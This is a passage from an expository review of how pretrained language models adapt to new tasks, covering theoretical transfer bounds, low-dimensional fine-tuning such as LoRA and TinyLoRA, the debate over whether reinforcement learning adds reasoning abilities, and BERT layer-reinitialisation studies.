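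The smallest singular value of a matrix, which is the smallest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures this difference. It is 0.02 for the first pair of columns and 0.8 for the second. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) proves an upper bound on the extra error on the new task after pretraining on $n$ examples. The bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the model's last linear layer.

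Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, had earlier allowed for imperfect pretraining without assuming any process behind the text. They started from the assumption that a task is "natural", meaning that a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. Wei and colleagues instead derived such a classifier from their hidden Markov model. For a natural task, Saunshi and colleagues proved that

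$$\text{loss}\le\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\epsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the loss of a good classifier that uses the true probabilities, $B$ is a limit on the size of its weights, and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the model's prediction loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how well pretraining covers the texts in the task, and is at most 0.01 if those texts make up 1% of the pretraining distribution.

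With $B=1$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\gamma=1$, pretraining error adds at most 0.2 to the loss. With $\gamma=0.01$, the limit rises to 2, which is too high to be useful because a classifier that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1 on the usual scale. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the task's texts. Saunshi and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for errors that are spread more evenly.

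The bound suggests another reason why prompts help. At the end of a film review, the next word is much more likely to be "The" than "great". A classifier that relies on rare words needs large weights, so $B$ is large. Adding "This movie is" makes adjectives likely, which allows smaller weights and a smaller $B$. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the prompt helps by excluding latent states.

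A model that predicts words well may still perform poorly on a task that depends on its scores before the softmax. *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* (Wu, Lee and Ge, 2023) constructs two such failures. In the first, a model lowers the score of a word whose probability is 0.00001. Lowering it by 10 increases the model's prediction error by at most 0.0002, but could reverse a label that depends on the score. Wu and colleagues consider such tasks unnatural and exclude them by ignoring very low scores. In the second, a model adds the same number to every score, which leaves its probabilities unchanged but can make the scores useless to a classifier with fixed thresholds. They found evidence that real models contain an "anchor vector", from which a classifier can estimate this shift. They proved that when an anchor vector exists, a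 small pretraining error guarantees a small error on a class of simple tasks.

### Information that the output leaves out

These theories explain success through the model's predicted probabilities, but heads often do better on the hidden states beneath them. Saunshi and colleagues compared several inputs to a linear classifier, all from the small version of GPT-2. One was the average of the output embeddings of all words, weighted by their predicted probabilities, which keeps the part of the predictions that a model of limited width can be expected to get right. Accuracy, in percent, was:

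| Input to the classifier | Film sentiment | With a written prompt | News topic | With a written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Probability-weighted average of output embeddings | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of at most 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Random projection of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
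| None (full fine-tuning) | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The probabilities of a few well-chosen words are enough to solve much of each task, which supports the view that classification resembles completing a sentence. But the hidden state did better in every comparison, and Saunshi and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Inexact pretraining is at most part of the reason. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated text from a random grammar so that they could calculate the true probabilities. A linear classifier given the exact probabilities at every position scored 71.2% and 39.7% on two tasks about sentence structure. The same kind of classifier scored 89.9% and 49.2% when given the hidden states of a transformer trained on that text. A second transformer, which they deliberately trained to transfer badly, had almost the same prediction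 loss, but a classifier given its hidden states scored only 83.1% and 42.3%.

Two models can therefore make equally good predictions and differ in how much a head can extract from their hidden states. Liu, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the training algorithm. They proved that, among solutions with equally low loss, the random noise in ordinary training favours flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In their experiments, flatter models transferred better. This complicates any theory that treats the pretrained model only as a source of probabilities, including that of Wei and colleagues.

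In the example with three states and two tokens, a hidden state might keep information that the output loses. Suppose that plot summary is always followed by praise at the next step, while praise and complaint persist. The two texts in the table have the same output now, but one step later the probability of "great" is 0.58 for the first and 0.90 for the second. To predict successive tokens well, a model needs to distinguish the two texts internally.

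Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of text from hidden Markov models, and found that a linear map could recover the posterior over latent states from the transformers' hidden states. They calculated the exact posterior after every sequence of tokens and fitted the map to these posteriors. For a process with three states, the final layer was enough to reproduce the intricate pattern of possible posteriors. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which posterior belonged to which text.

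Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two are equal. Many of its 36 possible posteriors lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The final layer did not represent all the differences between these posteriors, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered the posteriors. Distances between the recovered posteriors matched distances between the true ones ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same linear pattern in recurrent networks, so the pattern does not depend on attention.

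More recent theory deals with the hidden state directly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that text comes from a set of discrete concepts, with no particular structure connecting them. If $f(x)$ is the final hidden state for a text $x$, and $c_1, c_2,\dots$ are the possible combinations of concept values, they prove that approximately

$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log P(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

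where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Wei and colleagues' linear head recovers the posterior itself, while this result concerns its logarithm. For a task that asks which of two states is more likely, the difference is unimportant. For task weights of $(1,1,-1)$ it matters, because the sum of two probabilities is not a linear function of their logarithms.

The result still assumes that pretraining has converged to the true probabilities and that the text leaves little doubt about the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) keeps the second assumption when it restates the theorem. The result also does not solve the problem of having too many states. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so a hidden state with 4,096 numbers cannot preserve all their log probabilities independently.

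### Finding the head and the prompt

Wei and colleagues proved that suitable heads and prompts exist, but not that training will find them. This gap is minor for a linear head, because fitting one is a standard problem without false optima, although a head with very large weights may need many labelled examples. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) gives a learning guarantee for a broad class of latent-variable models, including mixtures of Gaussians and several other classical models. Pretraining provably helps when unlabelled data are much more plentiful than labelled data and the task is simpler to learn once the representation is available.

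Prompts are harder to train than heads because their effect passes through the whole network. Training found useful prompts in Wei and colleagues' simulations, but the gradients were so small that they vanished without full numerical precision.

There is also evidence that a real network cannot process every made-up token in the way the theorem assumes. Genewein and colleagues pretrained small networks on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. The bias acts as a latent state that never changes. To adapt a network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, they trained a soft prompt of six vectors, which gave optimal predictions. No prompt of six real flips did as well. After one head in six flips, for example, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is still 25%.

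The soft prompts that Genewein and colleagues trained failed when the target was an equal mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%. In Wei and colleagues' idealised model this would be easy, since a made-up token could have a high probability under those two biases and almost zero probability under the others. But a network trained on real flips only needs to represent the beliefs about the bias that real flips can produce. After $k$ heads and $m$ tails, the posterior for a bias $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^m$, which has a single peak, so no sequence of flips can produce peaks at both 20% and 80%. The trained soft prompts could not produce them either.

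Changing the weights could succeed where the prompts failed, because it can alter how the network updates its predictions. Wei and colleagues' proofs do not cover this case because they treat the pretrained model as a fixed function from text to probabilities. An analysis of full fine-tuning has to describe the weights that compute this function and how training changes them. Kumar and colleagues did this for networks with two linear layers, but Wei and colleagues consider it a major open question for non-linear networks.

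## Small changes to the weights

A soft prompt changes no weights, so the frozen layers still compare tokens in the same ways as before. Changing the weights removes that restriction, even if only a few trained numbers control the change. The minimum number needed depends on whether the task relies on something the model can already do or on material it has never seen.

### Training in a random subspace

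Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the smallest number of trained values that could adapt a model. Let $\theta_0$ be the list of all $D$ pretrained weights. They trained a short vector $z$ with $d$ entries and set the weights to

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz$$

The matrix $P$ is random and never changes. Because $z$ starts at zero, training begins from the pretrained model. Each entry of $z$ moves all the weights in proportions fixed by one column of $P$, so a $z$ with few entries can still alter the whole network. $\theta$ includes the weights of the new output head, so $z$ must determine those as well.

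The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured it for two paraphrase tasks: MRPC, with about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP, with 363,000 pairs of questions. These results come from a version of the method that uses some of the $d$ numbers to scale the update in each layer:

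| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large therefore needs less than a kilobyte of trained numbers for MRPC. RoBERTa has much the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, which suggests that pretraining lowers the dimension. To test this, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily, even though pretraining never used the tasks' data, and stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. As in the earlier comparison with random weights, the same small update achieves much less on a network with little pretraining.

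Larger models also tended to have lower dimensions, but this trend is less certain because it comes from existing models that differ in pretraining as well as size.

The 90% target is low. On a two-way task with balanced labels, 76.5% accuracy (90% of 85%) is only about three-quarters of the way from guessing, at 50%, to 85%, so 207 numbers give a rough solution. However, random directions are unlikely to be the best ones, and better directions might require fewer numbers. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) replaces the random directions with LoRA adapters of 20 to 30 different sizes and uses them to compare styles of written reasoning on GSM8K.

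Low dimension also helps explain why a few thousand examples can adapt hundreds of millions of weights without severe overfitting. For models trained in this way on $m$ examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues proved that test error exceeds training error by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. With $d=207$ and $m=3{,}700$, the square root is 0.24. If $d$ were the full number of weights in RoBERTa-large, roughly 355 million, the square root would be about 310 and the bound would be useless.

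### From LoRA to thirteen numbers

LoRA learns its directions instead of drawing them at random, but it needs many more trainable parameters. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning with about 0.8 million trainable parameters for RoBERTa-large and 37.7 million for GPT-3. Even at rank 1, updating every matrix in the layers of Llama 3 8B takes about 3 million in total.

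*LoRA-XS* (2024) shrinks the update by reusing directions from the pretrained matrix. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix $W$ as a sum of simple maps. Each map picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ maps with the largest singular values, written $U\Sigma V^\top$, and trains only a small matrix $R$ with $r$ rows and $r$ columns:

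$$W'=W+U\Sigma RV^\top$$

TinyLoRA, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced, builds $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_i$:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}z_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

Each matrix in the model has its own $P_i$, but all the matrices can share the same $u$ trained numbers $z_i$. In the simplest case, $r$ and $u$ are both 1, and each $P_i$ is a single random number $p$. The update changes each matrix's largest singular value from $\sigma$ to $\sigma(1+pz)$. Training adjusts only the shared number $z$, which increases this singular value in some matrices and decreases it in others.

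| Method | Frozen | Trained | Fewest numbers for Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | $W$ | $A$ and $B$ for each matrix | about 3 million |
| LoRA-XS | $W$, $U$, $\Sigma$, $V$ | $R$ for each matrix | 224 |
| TinyLoRA | $W$, $U$, $\Sigma$, $V$, all $P_i$ | one shared vector $z$ | 1 |

Morris and colleagues trained these adapters with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If $R_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$, its advantage is

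$$a_j=R_j-\text{mean}(R)$$

The method they used, GRPO, also divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one attempt in four is right, its advantage is 0.75 and the others have $-0.25$. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the rest less probable. For comparison, Morris and colleagues also trained adapters to reproduce ready-made solutions, which is supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the 7,500 GSM8K problems, reached these accuracies in percent:

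| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Before these runs, the model scored 76% on GSM8K. For a second set of runs, trained on harder problems from the MATH collection, Morris and colleagues give the same model a starting score of 88.2% on GSM8K, taken from earlier work. Training thirteen numbers raised that score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 15 points in the first set. Since the model is the same, the two starting scores presumably reflect different prompts or scoring, and part of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

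The second set of runs also included harder tests, which make the gain more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2. For the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, training 16 numbers gave less than a third of the full gain, so larger models again need smaller updates.

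Llama 3 barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and it generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen for the same result. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training thirteen parameters may partly work by retrieving solutions Qwen had already learned. That would make the result weaker evidence about reasoning, but it would still show that the weights already contained what the model needed to solve the problems.

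### How much a reward can teach

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, the GSM8K runs supplied at most 90,000 bits. The model wrote the attempts itself, so without the rewards they contain nothing new about the task. In supervised training, the model has to reproduce every token of an example, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. Morris and colleagues argue that a tiny adapter has no room for these details, and that rewards separate the relevant information from the rest.

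The company Thinking Machines Lab gives a more formal version of the argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The update from one attempt is the advantage $a$ times a gradient $S$, which depends only on the model and its own text. If $\rho$ stands for the unknown rule that assigns rewards, then, given the training so far,

$$I(Sa;\rho)\le H(a)$$

In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty in the advantage limits how much information each attempt at a problem can provide about the reward rule, regardless of the model's size. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits of information, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 LoRA. Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in that experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen's pretraining is known to have included data that improves its mathematics.

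Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, searched without gradients for good values of one to four TinyLoRA numbers. Their program tries a setting, counts how many training problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. On ten models, this matched or beat GRPO's gains. On the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, when each model always picked its most probable token, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 graded answers on average, compared with the 101,000 that GRPO used.

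However, supervised training may have done so badly because the text was unfamiliar to the model, and probably not because of the number of bits in it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained TinyLoRA adapters on text that the model wrote itself, with a stronger teacher supplying probabilities for every token. This signal is much denser than a reward, yet it led to rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning did in the same number of steps. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if supervised training used the model's own outputs.

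Morris and colleagues limited their claims to mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues also tested programming, general knowledge and database queries. With Qwen3.5-4B, the small adapters kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy across these four areas.

### What reinforcement learning changes in the output

If such small updates work, the trained model's answers should resemble the base model's. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. At each position in a base model's answer, they checked which token the trained version would have chosen next. The two models' choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, nearly always where the base model was uncertain. The trained model's choice was outside the base model's five most probable tokens at no more than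 0.12% of positions.

Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at each disagreement, which reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was almost guaranteed, because a base model corrected at every disagreement produces the trained model's text. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's choices only where the base model's uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold, which involved between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models and came close for another.

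They also tested how large an update the change requires. A rank-32 LoRA on the attention matrices, trained on 100 problems to imitate the trained model's token probabilities, matched that model's accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH for all four pairs. The adapter had only 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, but that is still millions of parameters, and token probabilities carry much more information than rewards. The small number of problems is more striking, because 100 solutions could hardly teach the mathematics needed for the whole test. Most of it must have been in the base model.

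Akgül and colleagues found that a base model can improve without a trained model to imitate. They sampled a few hundred of the base model's solutions to tens of problems, then trained it, at the points where it was unsure, to prefer the tokens that led to right answers. The resulting model matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning, at about a thousandth of the training cost.

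### Selecting abilities or adding them

These findings fit the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model can already do. The best-known case for it comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

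$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Pass@k can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt usually would not.

The models trained by reinforcement learning were better on the first attempt. But as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. At 32 billion parameters and 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva benchmark. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

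Other papers have found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), given 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning rarely corrected physics errors that the base model made in all 64 samples, even with a different reward or more training.

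This is because the formula gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all the attempts at a problem fail, so the model learns nothing from that problem. In the controlled experiments of *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning improved only models that already had some chance of producing a complete solution. It produced large gains after supervised training had first shown a model how to combine the steps.

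Other work reports new abilities. The usual counterexample is ProRL, which uses more training steps, a wider range of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. *What Broke & Why* leaves open whether ProRL would have changed that result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective, and its model solved three problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model solved. Both of those models assigned its solutions a low probability. *KARL* (2026) trained agents that search for information, and the trained model solved more problems in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen.

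Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model lacked an ability. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails sixteen times in a row 72% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out, so in principle it can produce any written answer if it has unlimited attempts. A comparison therefore has a clear meaning only at a stated number of attempts.

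Seen this way, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a solution needs ten correct decisions, and the base model makes each one with probability 0.4. It solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.95, the model succeeds 60% of the time. The trained model usually solves a problem that the base model would almost never solve, even though every correct decision was already among the base model's likely choices, consistent with what Akgül and colleagues found. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, which is one reason to measure in bits how much adaptation adds.

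The remaining disagreement is about how far training can go. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information, which change what the model can reach. Short runs may also understate the gains. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about the training recipes of early 2025 on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they don't establish a limit for longer or more varied training.

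### Room for new material

Learning facts or skills from new text makes heavier demands on an update. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics in two ways. Continued pretraining used billions of tokens of raw text, and instruction tuning used a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tested the models on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The best scores, in percent, were:

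| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on questions and answers when its rank was high enough, but it fell behind on raw text, and the gap grew with more data. The weight updates from full fine-tuning had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those typical of LoRA.

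The smaller update also caused less forgetting after training on raw code. The model trained with LoRA averaged 61.7% on three tests of general knowledge and common sense, against 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less even when it fits the new task equally well, although it can forget more at large learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop on earlier material with standard LoRA.

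*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, is more favourable to LoRA, reporting that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets when applied to all layers with a suitable learning rate. LoRA falls behind once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. The article cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical training text at around 1 bit per token.

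These figures largely reconcile the two studies. A rank-256 LoRA on all the layers of Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, enough to store 1.3 billion bits, whereas Biderman and colleagues' raw code contained roughly 20 billion bits. A rank-16 LoRA can store about 80 million bits, close to the size of their coding questions and answers, and it reached only 35.8% on HumanEval after four passes through that data. The calculation is crude because it counts the bits needed to memorise a text perfectly, and useful learning requires fewer.

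Even with enough capacity, LoRA can add little knowledge. In *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, Rüdiger and Raschka (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on a German history book of about 100,000 tokens, published after the model's training data ended. Their rank-32 LoRA had nearly 17 million trainable parameters, far more than the book requires. But on 102 multiple-choice questions about the book, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose only from 27.4% to 29.4%.

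Rüdiger and Raschka's own method, MiCA, reached 39.2%. It sets $B$ in the LoRA formula to the output directions with the smallest singular values, freezes it, and trains only $A$. LoRA-XS uses the directions with the largest singular values instead. Rüdiger and Raschka reason that the strongest directions already hold general knowledge, so new facts fit better in those that the pretrained matrix hardly uses.

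The evidence for this is thin. MiCA beat LoRA by ten questions on the history book. Full fine-tuning scored 30.4%, but it had one pass through the book, while the adapters had eight. In a direct comparison on 300 questions about recent blog posts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.6% with the smallest directions, 74.2% with the largest and 73.8% with a random selection, against 72.9% before training. *Least but not Last* (2026) reports the best results with directions in the middle of the range, also by small margins.

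Where the adapters were placed may matter more than their capacity, since an adapter with enough capacity for a book can still learn little from it if it is in the wrong part of the network. Rüdiger and Raschka applied LoRA and MiCA only to the query and value matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on the attention layers alone did clearly worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of parameters, and that adding attention to the feed-forward layers did not improve results further.

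## Full fine-tuning and the role of inherited weights

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so researchers can't attribute the result to a frozen part of the model. They can instead reinitialise some of the pretrained layers with random weights, fine-tune the whole network, and measure how much worse it performs. Tamkin and colleagues did this with BERT in 2020. The network keeps its size and architecture, so any loss of accuracy comes from a worse starting point rather than a smaller model.

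### Reinitialising BERT's layers

The experiments used three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). In the main experiment, Tamkin and colleagues kept the pretrained weights in the first $k$ of BERT's 12 layers, reinitialised the remaining layers, and then fine-tuned the whole network, for each $k$ from 0 to 12. They always kept the pretrained word embeddings, so the network was not wholly random even at $k=0$. The training sets had 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, though CoLA is too small for the largest size. Each layer of BERT adds its output to its input, so the network can learn to bypass a random layer that hurts performance.

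How much a pretrained layer helped depended heavily on the amount of training data. With many examples, most of the gain came from the early layers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network can learn substitutes for its middle and later layers when the dataset is large, but relies on what those layers already do when it is small. Some layers that helped greatly with more data gave almost no benefit with 500 examples. This makes sense if an early layer is useful only when the layers above it can process its output, since 500 examples are too few to train a stack of randomly initialized layers. Only SST-2 with 500 examples departed from the trend.

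For comparison, Tamkin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the average of the frozen hidden states at each layer. These probes scored near chance in the first six layers, yet on all three tasks, keeping the pretrained weights in only those layers gave much better fine-tuned models than reinitialising all twelve. The probing and fine-tuning results agreed better when data was scarce. Their explanation is that a small dataset allows few updates before the network overfits, so the weights stay close to their pretrained values and fine-tuning resembles probing.

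The near-chance probe scores are surprisingly low. In the IMDb experiment described earlier, probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT. Wu, Liu and Potts (2021), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, found that a classifier that ignored word order scored 0.59 on a three-way version of SST-2, against 0.33 for guessing. The average of BERT's early hidden states should contain at least as much information as that classifier used, so Tamkin and colleagues' probes may have been undertrained. Even if the early scores were somewhat higher, the two measures would still disagree, because the probes improved mainly in the upper half of the network, while the fine-tuned models gained most from the lower half when they had plenty of data.

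In another experiment, with 5,000 examples, Tamkin and colleagues reinitialised or preserved blocks of three neighbouring layers. The useful layers differed by task. For QNLI, nearly all the benefit of pretraining came from the first four layers. Performance on SST-2 fell most when middle layers were reinitialised, while the effects on CoLA were more even across layers. Reinitialising one layer at a time made almost no difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. The layers evidently overlap enough that the network can compensate for the loss of any one of them, so it is hard to say that a particular layer stores a particular skill.

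Most of the benefit of pretraining BERT depends on how its layers work together, rather than on each layer having well-scaled weights that are easy to train. Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the pretrained layers at random before fine-tuning, which left each layer's weights unchanged, and on average the model performed not much better than one with randomly initialized layers. The same orderings tended to be good or bad for all three tasks, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 over ten shuffles.

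These experiments show why the transferability of parameters needs its own measure. Reinitialisation tests what the whole network can learn to do with a layer, including after fine-tuning has changed that layer. A probe cannot test this because it uses only the layer's current output.

Wu, Liu and Potts tested the value of pretrained weights in a more extreme case. They replaced each word in the training and test sentences with another word of similar frequency, so that "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". This made BERT's features for the words misleading. After fine-tuning on the scrambled text, BERT still got 82% of QNLI examples right, compared with 91% on normal English. A smaller recurrent network with pretrained word vectors reached only 68% even on normal English. BERT did much worse on the scrambled tasks when its weights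 stayed frozen or started out random, so it needed both the inherited weights and further training of them. Tasks that label individual words transferred less well, and the score for recognising names fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

### Where fine-tuning changes the network

Early studies of BERT and its relatives found that fine-tuning caused the largest changes near the output. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) reported this pattern in three models. Fine-tuning sometimes made linguistic properties easier for a probe to find, but the gain was rarely larger than that from pooling the untuned model's hidden states in a better way.

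Fine-tuning can also make information harder to extract. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned models for tasks such as sentiment analysis and then probed them for parts of speech. BERT generally retained this information up to layer 9. In RoBERTa and the similar XLNet, it began to fade around layer 5, and probing accuracy eventually fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The upper layers apparently lost grammatical information that the new task did not need. The lower layers also mattered more for task accuracy. Removing RoBERTa's top six layers lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 86.4% to 84.4%, while removing its bottom six lowered it to 61.6%.

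Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart, even when a linear classifier could already separate them. This can harm other tasks. For example, part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, and fine-tuning BERT for it drew together the hidden states for 40 different functions of prepositions. A probe's accuracy on those functions fell from 87.8% to 83.2%, whereas fine-tuning on the functions themselves raised it to 89.6%. Even in the upper layers, however, the distances between labels remained clearly correlated with those before fine-tuning.

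Fine-tuning also changes current models more near the output. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their index of geometric similarity equals 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same shape. For the largest OLMo 2, the index stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model, the attention weights moved about twice as far in the final layer as in the early ones.

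The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues divided each model into five segments and put LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the total number of trained parameters roughly constant. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 37.5% with adapters in one middle segment and 28% with adapters at every depth. The advantage was only three points for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models. Training only the top segment of the smallest model gave 13.5%, against 19% for adapters at every depth. They also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, but in their main example this changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to show where the adaptation is.

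### Grafting a skill onto the pretrained model

A more direct way to find the weights behind a skill is to transplant them. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, started with the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ of RoBERTa-base. A mask $\gamma$, with a 0 or 1 for every weight, selects the ones to transplant:

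$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

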